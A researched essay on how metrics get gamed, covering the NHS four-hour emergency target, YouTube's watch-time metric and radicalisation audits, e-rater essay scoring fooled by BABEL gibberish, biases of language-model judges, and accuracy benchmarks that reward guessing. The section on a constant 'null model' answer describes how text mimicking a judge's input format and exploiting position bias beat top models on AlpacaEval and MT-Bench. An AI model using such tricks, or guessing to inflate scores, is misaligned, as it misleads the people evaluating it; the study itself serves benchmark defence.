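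A graph of how long patients stayed has a huge spike just before the four-hour (240-minute) target. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching", and they use it to estimate what would have happened without the threshold. Gruber and colleagues assumed that the target did not affect patients who left within 180 minutes or stayed for a very long time. They fitted a smooth curve to those two groups and extended it across the middle range. They put the upper limit of that range at 400 minutes because this made the surplus of patients before four hours equal the shortage after it. The gap between the curve and the real data gives the effect of the target. The target cut the average stay by 21 minutes for patients in the affected range, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from above four hours to below.

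Deaths need another step. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to before the line would raise the death rate there even if nobody's treatment changed. The economists therefore worked out the rate one would expect from the new mix of patients:

expected rate = ρ × (rate among those who would have left in time anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate among those moved),

where ρ is the share who would have left in time anyway. If, for instance, 70 per cent would have left in time and 2 per cent of them die, while 4 per cent of the other 30 per cent die, the expected rate is 2.6 per cent. Any difference between this and the observed rate is the effect of the target on patients' health.

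Thirty days after the visit, the observed mortality rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than expected, a fall of 14 per cent. After a year the fall was about 3 per cent. Gruber and colleagues kept the 14 per cent figure in the 2023 journal version.

The same data show clear signs of gaming. The target raised hospital admissions by 12 per cent among the affected patients, but the additional admissions did not significantly increase procedures or days spent in hospital. Gruber and colleagues describe them as placeholders, used to stop the waiting-time clock. The government pays hospitals for each admission, and total costs over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent. On the cautious assumption that the benefit lasts only one year, the added cost is about $43,000 per year of life saved, slightly above the most that British authorities normally accept and well below the usual American benchmark of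 $100,000.

Gruber and colleagues' comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, were saving lives. They compared groups of patients for whom the target had changed one of these more than the other. For the most serious diagnoses, the target cut waits by more than average but did not raise admissions by more, and deaths fell most in those groups. When the wards were crowded, it raised admissions by less but cut waits about as much as usual, and the fall in deaths was no smaller. Shorter waits probably helped because doctors in a hurry speed up care for everyone, including people whose condition is urgent but hard to recognise.

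The study assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through to meet the target were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed longer. Gruber and colleagues tested this and found no difference in age or in the share who came by ambulance. The hurried patients did have slightly worse medical histories, which would, if anything, make the estimated fall in deaths too small. Staff could also have entered false times, but the final digits of the recorded times suggest that they did so in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. A more serious limitation is that the study counts only what happened to patients after they entered the emergency department. It would miss anyone harmed in an ambulance queue, in an eye clinic or because a hospital cancelled their operation. The estimate also describes hospitals nearly a decade after the target came in, with the staff and software they had by then, and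 may not apply to the first years, when hospitals were rushing to meet it.

Later research also links long waits to deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. This is a correlation, and sicker or more complicated patients may wait longer, but it fits the bunching result.

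Hospitals gamed the four-hour target, but the target very probably saved lives, because a long wait is a cause of bad outcomes as well as a sign of a badly run department. A hospital that shortens waits to please the government still shortens them, and some patients live who would have died. By contrast, a developer who trains a coding system only on the layout that the grader likes raises the score without improving the programs. Some of the hospitals' tactics were useless or harmful, but hospitals also met the target without cheating, and cheating was apparently not their main method.

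### Why YouTube counted minutes

YouTube once designed its search results and suggestions to attract views. In a 2012 blog post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it explained that this had rewarded videos that drew clicks, often with a suggestive thumbnail, even if people stopped watching straight away. From then on, YouTube would favour videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on whatever people watched next. It reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found.

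Watch time was therefore a fix for a metric that creators were already gaming, and at first it seems to have worked. In 2021 YouTube recalled that views fell by 20 per cent immediately after the change. According to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*, most of the videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear.

Guillaume Chaslot, the former YouTube engineer, alleged that the new metric had the worse side effect of favouring conspiracy theories, because someone who comes to believe that the rest of the media is lying will spend more time on YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky repeat this allegation and link YouTube's algorithm to radicalisation and white supremacy. Their case combines three claims that could each be true without the others: that watch time is a poor proxy for satisfaction, that creators gamed it, and that recommendations radicalised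 viewers.

### Watch time as a measure of satisfaction

The claim that watch time is a poor proxy is the best supported, and YouTube largely accepts it. The company wrote in 2021 that "not all watchtime is equal", and that it did not want viewers to regret the videos they had watched. The metric is also flawed because a viewer who gives up on a 40-minute video after ten minutes adds more watch time than one who enjoys a three-minute video to the end. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on recommending short videos, notes that video length affects watch time, and that surveys can reveal interest that watch time and likes miss. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier studies, one of them from Google, in which survey answers matched people's preferences better than their behaviour did.

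YouTube has responded by adding metrics. It asks viewers to rate videos they have watched and uses the answers to calculate "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider worthwhile. It runs millions of these surveys a month, according to Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*. After public criticism, the company also worked on two new internal metrics, one of them called "quality watch time". 9to5Google, citing Bloomberg, reported that it had not yet decided how to define quality. YouTube's current description of the system, *Recommendations*, lists viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, subscriptions and survey answers among its signals, and says the company also considers a channel's reputation. In a 2025 interview quoted by Search Engine Journal, a YouTube representative said the company tries to understand how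 viewers feel as well as what they do.

This looks a lot like the slate of metrics that Thomas and Uminsky recommend, with some of their qualitative evidence reduced to survey scores. But a recommender has to rank videos, so it still combines the signals into one result that creators can optimize for. Most views never get a survey rating, and the people who answer may not be typical, but surveys still measure satisfaction more directly than minutes watched.

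### Did creators game it?

The evidence that creators gamed watch time is thinner. The misleading thumbnails are a good example of gaming, but they exploited views. For the period after 2012, Thomas and Uminsky rely on Chaslot, who collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019 and counted the channels from which YouTube had recommended each one. A video from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, was an extreme outlier. Chaslot inferred that Russians had become skilled at manipulating the algorithm. This may be right, but a count of recommendations doesn't show what RT did to get them, and the video drew only about 55,000 views.

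Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, point out that creators depend on the algorithm for their reach and adjust their videos to suit it. They compared what channels produced with what people watched over time and found that viewing mostly followed production. For anger, however, the influence ran in both directions among people whose views had become more extreme, so channels also seemed to be adapting to what this audience watched.

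Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether viewers are glad they watched. If an angry video holds people for half an hour, the creator has raised watch time, but has raised satisfaction too only if they don't regret watching. Neither watch time alone nor any of this evidence can distinguish the two cases. Some creators very likely padded videos or stoked outrage to increase watch time, but nobody seems to have established how common that was or how much it changed what people saw.

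### Did recommendations radicalise viewers?

Thomas and Uminsky cite Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) for the claim about radicalisation. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" openly promoted them.

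They first went through 72 million comments and tracked the people who wrote them. Many users who had at first commented only on the milder channels later commented on Alt-right ones, and they made up a significant part of the Alt-right's commenters. This is decent evidence that some people moved towards extreme content, but it does not show how they got there, which could have been through recommendations, searches, links from other sites or friends.

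The researchers then collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who follows them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated user came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, which are closer to what most viewers follow, it happened about once in 2,000. None of the recommendations were personalised, so real users with a viewing history might have seen something different. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that these shortcomings ruled out "bold claims" about whether the algorithm steers people towards extremes. Thomas and Uminsky nevertheless cite the study for "recommendation algorithms contributing to radicalization", a stronger claim than its recommendation data can support.

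Later audits gave mixed results. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports that in earlier studies using bots with no viewing history, between 5 and 16 per cent of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. It argues that such bots probably underestimate the problem, because they never set off the feedback between what a person watches and what YouTube recommends next. Results from bots with a viewing history are also hard to interpret. If a bot trained on far-right videos gets more of them, YouTube may only be recommending what a far-right viewer would have looked for anyway.

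Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They took the viewing histories of 125 real Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations, by taking the top suggestion in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The team scored each video by how partisan its channel was and calculated

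preference = partisanship of the person's own videos − partisanship of the recommended videos.

A positive number means that people chose more partisan videos than the algorithm would have given them. The number was positive for all three kinds of recommendation and highest for the heaviest far-right viewers, but there was little difference for people who watched centrist news. In a second experiment, bots switched from watching far-right videos to watching moderate ones. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage.

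Manoel Ribeiro, who had led the 2019 audit, was a co-author. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes him as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

This experiment is the strongest evidence against the radicalisation claim, but it compares the algorithm with the choices of people who may have used YouTube for years. If recommendations had slowly shaped a viewer's tastes before the experiment began, their effect would appear as the viewer's own preference. Tufekci's school cafeteria would pass the same test if the children had come to want even more sugar than it served.

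Testing whether recommendations change people requires an experiment on people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of the YouTube interface and randomly assigned about 9,000 participants to different recommendations for videos on gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the four experiments, some people got mostly videos that agreed with the one they had just watched, and others got an even mix. The fourth showed people a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos. The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes to either subject. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary from CSSLab, where some of the team work, reports one exception, a slight move to the right among conservatives. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the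 study is evidence against sudden changes in attitude but provides little evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 American adults in 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the time between. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs with 286 whose views had hardly changed. The first group had watched videos with about 7 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance. But their exposure to both fell over the year, whereas a steady slide into angrier videos would have increased it. Because the histories don't record what YouTube recommended, they can't show whether the algorithm or the viewer was responsible for the difference between the groups.

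Some recent work finds a bias in the recommendations themselves. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 12,000 browsing sessions in YouTube's French "News" section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Their bots had no viewing history, so viewers' preferences could not explain the results. YouTube gave disproportionate space to far-left and far-right politicians and little to newspapers and radio stations. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports that another team studied Shorts, YouTube's feed of very short videos, and found that the algorithm tends to lead viewers of political videos towards ordinary entertainment.

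The French result is compatible with the findings from the counterfactual bots. A newcomer to the news section may see too much of the political extremes, while a committed partisan sees less of them than they would choose. Neither study measures whether anyone's opinions changed. The combined evidence makes it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations have pushed large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremism in recent years, but it does not rule out slow effects or effects on small groups.

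The study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues also leaves the years that Thomas and Uminsky were writing about largely unexamined. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, which it says cut the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70 per cent. Chaslot's warnings, and most of the alarm about radicalisation, date from before then. Hosseinmardi and colleagues collected their data after the change and limit their conclusions to that period. They point out that testing the older system would require rebuilding YouTube as it was before the change, which as far as they know is impossible.

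## Automatic graders, from essay software to language models

Thomas and Uminsky also cite essay-grading software as an example of how people game metrics. They reported that at least 22 American states used it, and objected that it mainly measures features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, so computer-generated gibberish scores well. AI developers now rely on language models to grade the answers of other language models. These graders work very differently from essay software, but both can reward surface features that usually accompany good writing, and both have given top marks to text that no human reader would accept.

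### How e-rater builds a score

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, openly acknowledged that it used proxies. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example of diction. A computer could not judge whether a word was apt, but it could count the words that were not on a list of common ones, and students with better diction tend to use more of these less common words.

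The best-studied modern program is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) has used since 1999. ETS runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are rates of error in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation) and style. A feature called organisation compares the essay with a standard five-paragraph plan, and one called development measures the average length of its parts. Two more measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of human-marked essays on the same topic.

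The program then adds the features up:

score = A + B × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀).

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the essay exceeds the average on a feature, and w is the weight of that feature. The constants A and B scale the scores to have the same average and spread as a human marker's. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights, while the two topic-specific features together had about 15 per cent of the total weight.

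Suppose an automatic grader scores essays only on organisation, rare vocabulary and grammar, weighted at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, with no measure of whether they make sense. A meaningless essay is 1 standard deviation above average on organisation, 2 on vocabulary and 0.5 on grammar, so its weighted average is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.2. If the weighted averages of ordinary essays have a standard deviation of 0.6, the meaningless essay is 2 standard deviations above the mean. If the grader scales its scores to match human marks, which average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, the essay receives 5.5 out of 6.

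E-rater performs well on ordinary essays. Attali and Burstein found that it agreed with a human marker about as often as two human markers agreed with each other. They did not think this was enough to validate it, because a program that measured only an essay's length would do almost as well. They therefore also studied nearly 2,000 school students who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores were more consistent between the two essays than a single human marker's, and they correlated almost perfectly with human scores after allowing for measurement error. But these students had little reason to tailor their essays to the program, so the result is not evidence of how well it scores students who do.

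Length is an obvious target for such students. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, cite a study in which length accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance in e-rater's scores. They add that length is one of the strongest predictors of human marks too, since good writers tend to write more. Length is therefore a reasonable proxy for quality unless writers pad their essays.

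### Differences between groups of candidates

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014), a study by ETS researchers, compared scores from e-rater and human markers by gender, ethnicity and country, and reported almost identical averages for most groups. The main exception was essays from mainland China, which e-rater scored much higher than human markers did. Perelman quotes the original 2012 study, which put the gap at over half a point on the GRE's six-point scale and suggested that coaching schools were teaching students to memorise long passages. A human marker may notice that a memorised passage is slightly off the topic, but e-rater would register good grammar and structure.

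The researchers found no such gap for Taiwan, which shares a language with mainland China. This fits the coaching explanation, but coaching may not be the only cause. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, another 2012 study found that e-rater also tended to inflate the TOEFL scores of students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong. However, the program gave African Americans' GRE essays lower scores than human graders did. Perelman thinks this is because it is good at spotting non-standard verb forms and bad at spotting missing articles, which are a more typical mistake for Mandarin speakers.

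Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, examined essays from an older version of the GRE to find the cause of these gaps. They concluded that human markers seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A marker might decide that an essay without an argument can get at most 2, however good its grammar. In a weighted sum, good grammar always makes up for some of what is missing. An earlier research summary, *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014), also found that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and occasionally undervalued content.

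Thomas and Uminsky cite the 2018 study as evidence that essay software "rewards sophisticated garbage". They do not mention that the gaps did not harm candidates' results. ETS used e-rater only to check the human mark, and a large enough disagreement triggered further review. Bridgeman and colleagues took their findings to support using e-rater this way rather than averaging the two scores.

ETS later moved to averaging anyway. By 2020, according to a web page Perelman quotes, a GRE essay received the average of the human and e-rater scores if the two closely agreed, and the average of two human scores if they did not. This still keeps large e-rater errors out of the final score, but half of any small error remains. If a marker gives 4, e-rater gives 4.4 and ETS counts that as close agreement, the candidate gets 4.2.

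### Essays without meaning

In 2014 Perelman, a retired director of writing programmes at MIT, and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay. Its sentences are mostly grammatical and full of long, rare words, but they make no sense. The team met once a week and finished the program in four weeks. All four scoring programs they could access gave its essays high marks.

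Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater is the only grader. Every essay scored at least 4, and 16 scored the maximum of 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. He made the longer essays by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones.

ETS confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5. None of the essays triggered the program's existing flags for off-topic or repetitive writing. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammar gave somewhat lower scores on some tasks, but they were still far higher than the essays deserved.

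Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from real ones, using only the features that e-rater already calculated. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. Every BABEL essay scored higher than every real essay on the measure of rare vocabulary, and e-rater had kept adding points for it, which is a clear example of extremal Goodhart. When the researchers ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human markers had given all but one of those the lowest mark or none. In an important exam, ETS would send a flagged essay to another person.

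Perelman calls Cahill and colleagues' detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam room. But candidates can learn its methods, such as padding and memorising rare words, and he argues that a detector for pure gibberish would miss essays written this way. Cahill and colleagues partly agree. They write that their detector deals with only one strategy, and that essays with a little nonsense mixed in would be harder to identify.

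How much a real student could gain is less clear. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80 and 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman replies that 5 per cent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Neither experiment tested what a well-coached student can do in 30 minutes. BABEL shows that e-rater does not measure meaning, but it does not show that many students have gained from this.

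The human marker is a stronger safeguard than the detector, because a person can also catch tricks that ETS has not thought of. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* states that e-rater cannot read, and that ETS pairs it with human markers in important tests but uses it alone in practice tests. This may be changing. TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring*, a blog post, quotes an ETS document in which AI "manages most of the scoring" while people review a sample, though the blogger found the wording vague and was unsure what it meant for TOEFL. If people read only a sample, a trick that works on the software will usually go unnoticed.

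### Essays written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce essays that are polished but shallow. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE topics. GRE markers and e-rater both scored all the essays. The markers did not know that AI had written them.

E-rater gave every model a higher average than the human markers did. Human markers gave essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o an average of 4.67, and e-rater gave them 5.32. The gap was largest for the lowest-scoring model, an early version of Meta's Llama, which averaged 1.82 with human markers and 4.04 with e-rater. E-rater therefore made the models look more alike than they were, with averages that spanned only 1.3 points, compared with about three for the human markers. The human markers scored Google's Gemini highest, while e-rater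 scored GPT-4o highest.

Jiangang Hao, a co-author who directs research at ETS, denies that this is a flaw in e-rater. He explains in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) that ETS trained the program on human essays, in which good grammar and clear structure tend to accompany good reasoning, and that AI has weakened this link. He thinks the problem mainly affects homework and other unsupervised writing, since ETS can keep AI out of exam rooms. This is a fair defence of e-rater in the setting it was built for, but it doesn't help teachers who use such software on homework. Hao recommends screening for AI-written text and giving more weight to evidence and reasoning, though these are much harder to count than errors.

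### Language models as judges

AI developers also have to grade open-ended answers. A request to plan a holiday has many good answers, so a benchmark cannot check a model's reply against an answer key, as it can with arithmetic, or run automatic tests on it, as it can with code. People can compare replies, and the website Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, but collecting enough votes for a new model may take weeks or months. Developers therefore often use a language model to judge the replies.

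In pairwise grading, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. In rubric grading, it receives one answer and a set of criteria or a scale, and returns a score. On the benchmark MT-Bench, for example, the judge scores answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval uses pairwise grading to compare each new model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The new model's win rate is the average probability, as a percentage, that the judge prefers its answer. In 2024 the baseline and the judge were both GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released in 2023.

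These judges are known to favour longer answers, answers with lists, and whichever answer comes first. AlpacaEval puts the two answers in random order to deal with the bias towards the first. Its designers did not at first correct for length, because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. But when AlpacaEval became a leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

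In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the length of answers affected scores. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9 per cent of comparisons with its own normal answers. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3 per cent. A single sentence of instructions therefore moved the same model's score by 41 points.

Judges may also favour their own style. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate of 45.5 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7 per cent and Claude gave them 28.2 per cent. Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, but the gap was largest for its own answers. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first. This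 was a small preliminary check, and a bias of that size could easily change the order of models with closer win rates.

Different kinds of graders can have different biases. The Hechinger Report writes that when ETS researchers tried a language model as an essay marker, its scores for Asian American students differed from those of human markers, this time to the students' disadvantage. An organisation that replaces e-rater with a language model would therefore have to compare machine and human scores for each group again.

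### Taking length out of the score

Dubois and colleagues repaired AlpacaEval by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions, which in simplified form is

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(quality + φ × tanh(d) + difficulty),

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The quality term depends on which two models are competing, and the difficulty term allows for the fact that some instructions suit one model better than the other. The difference in length, d, is in standard deviations, and φ measures how strongly it sways the judge. The tanh function levels off, so that making a long answer even longer has little further effect. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the remaining probabilities over all the instructions.

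Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, φ is 1, its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the difficulty term is zero. The length term is then tanh(1), or about 0.76, so the judge picks the model with probability logistic(0.36), or 59 per cent. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40 per cent, so the model wins more often than the baseline only because its answers are longer.

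With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent when the researchers asked for more or less detail. Some models with short answers rose sharply. One version of GPT-4 went from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places. Open models trained on preference judgements fell the most, as one would expect if their developers had been exploiting the length bias, perhaps unintentionally.

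The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also call Chatbot Arena a silver standard rather than a gold one, because its voters may reward style over accuracy. The correlation therefore does not show how well the judge would agree with experts.

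Length control leaves the other biases in place. Developers could add similar terms for lists or for a judge's own style, but only for biases already identified. The method also treats length as irrelevant to quality. If a model's longer answers are better because they include a necessary step, the regression may remove some of the credit for that step.

Some sensitivity to length also remains. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's corrected win rate still ranged from 23 to 29 per cent, depending on how long the model was told to make its answers. The paper instead favours stating the desired length in each question, so that the judge can check whether the model kept to it.

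The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues took a set of poor GPT-4 answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that compared well with the baseline and were about as long. Because the bad answers were now also the short ones, the regression attributed their losses to length. The win rate rose from 3.7 per cent before correction to 25.9 per cent after it. A penalty on large values of φ brought this down to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

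### A constant answer that won

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how high a score deliberate cheating could earn. They entered a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the question. A human judge would never prefer that text, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the null model matched or beat the best verified models on three popular benchmarks.

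| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Texts that contained only self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful text imitated the layout of the form in which the judge receives the answers, so the judge mistook part of the submission for the form. It also exploited the judge's preference for the first answer. A hand-written version won 76.8 per cent of the time, and an automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5 per cent.

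Length control made the result worse by raising the constant answer's win rate on AlpacaEval almost ten points, from 76.9 per cent. Because the text was short, the correction increased its score to offset the grader's preference for longer answers.

Zheng and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and do not accuse any developer of doing it. Anyone who read the submitted text would have noticed the trick, as a human marker would notice a BABEL essay. The researchers warn that a cheat could use a language model to write something less conspicuous, but they did not test this. The scores came from a 2023 judge, and newer judges may be easier or harder to fool. The researchers developed the text on a public set of questions, without access to the benchmark questions, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

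## Accuracy scores that reward guessing

A benchmark can do harm even when nobody cheats and the grader marks every answer correctly. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

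They compare the model to a student who bluffs on an exam because a blank answer earns no points. If guessing raises accuracy, developers who keep the versions and methods that score best will tend to end up with models that guess, even if nobody wants that.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if it is one in a thousand. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

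p − (1 − p) × L,

which is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A test-maker who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold t should therefore set

L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9.

Two systems with the same knowledge can score differently if one guesses when unsure and the other abstains. If a test has 100 questions, both systems might be certain of 60 answers, all of them right, and have a 25 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The guesser gets about 70 right and 30 wrong, so under right-or-wrong grading it wins by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser scores about 70 − 90 = −20, and the abstainer still scores 60.

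India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT took off marks for wrong answers and told candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want AI benchmarks to do the same, with the confidence threshold and the penalty stated in each question.

### How common the problem is

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies out of 10, and it may also reward guessing. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which could include "I don't know", but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors. Ten is a small sample, but it includes several tests that OpenAI and Google cite when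 they release models.

Sometimes the problem is how people report a benchmark's results, not how it was designed. OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, to sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as it can while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that people still often quote only the accuracy figure.

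Two OpenAI models were compared on SimpleQA, first with no mention of the scoring and then with an instruction to guess because only right answers would count.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
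| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks better in the first test, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappeared once both models were guessing, so the lead came from guessing more often, not from knowing more. GPT-5-mini had also mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got fewer than six more right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives SimpleQA figures from the company's report on GPT-5, which show the same pattern. The newer model answered 22 per cent of questions correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly.

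Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent. When the models were told that each wrong answer would lose one point, the remedy raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 18 to 30 points per 100 questions.

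Accuracy scores therefore do create an incentive to guess, and they can penalize a remedy that works. Neither the proof nor the experiments establish how much of today's hallucination this incentive causes. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so accuracy does not always decide what developers do. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and this happened while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

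### Benchmarks that subtract wrong answers

The best-known of the new tests that penalize wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Wrong answers carry a penalty of 1 and abstentions score 0, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 0.5, the implied threshold. Anthropic used the same rule, calling it "net score", in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

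*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models had a penalised score above zero at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it failed to get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. In Artificial Analysis's figures from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy, with 57 per cent, but third on the penalised score, with 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

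Scores have since risen a lot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

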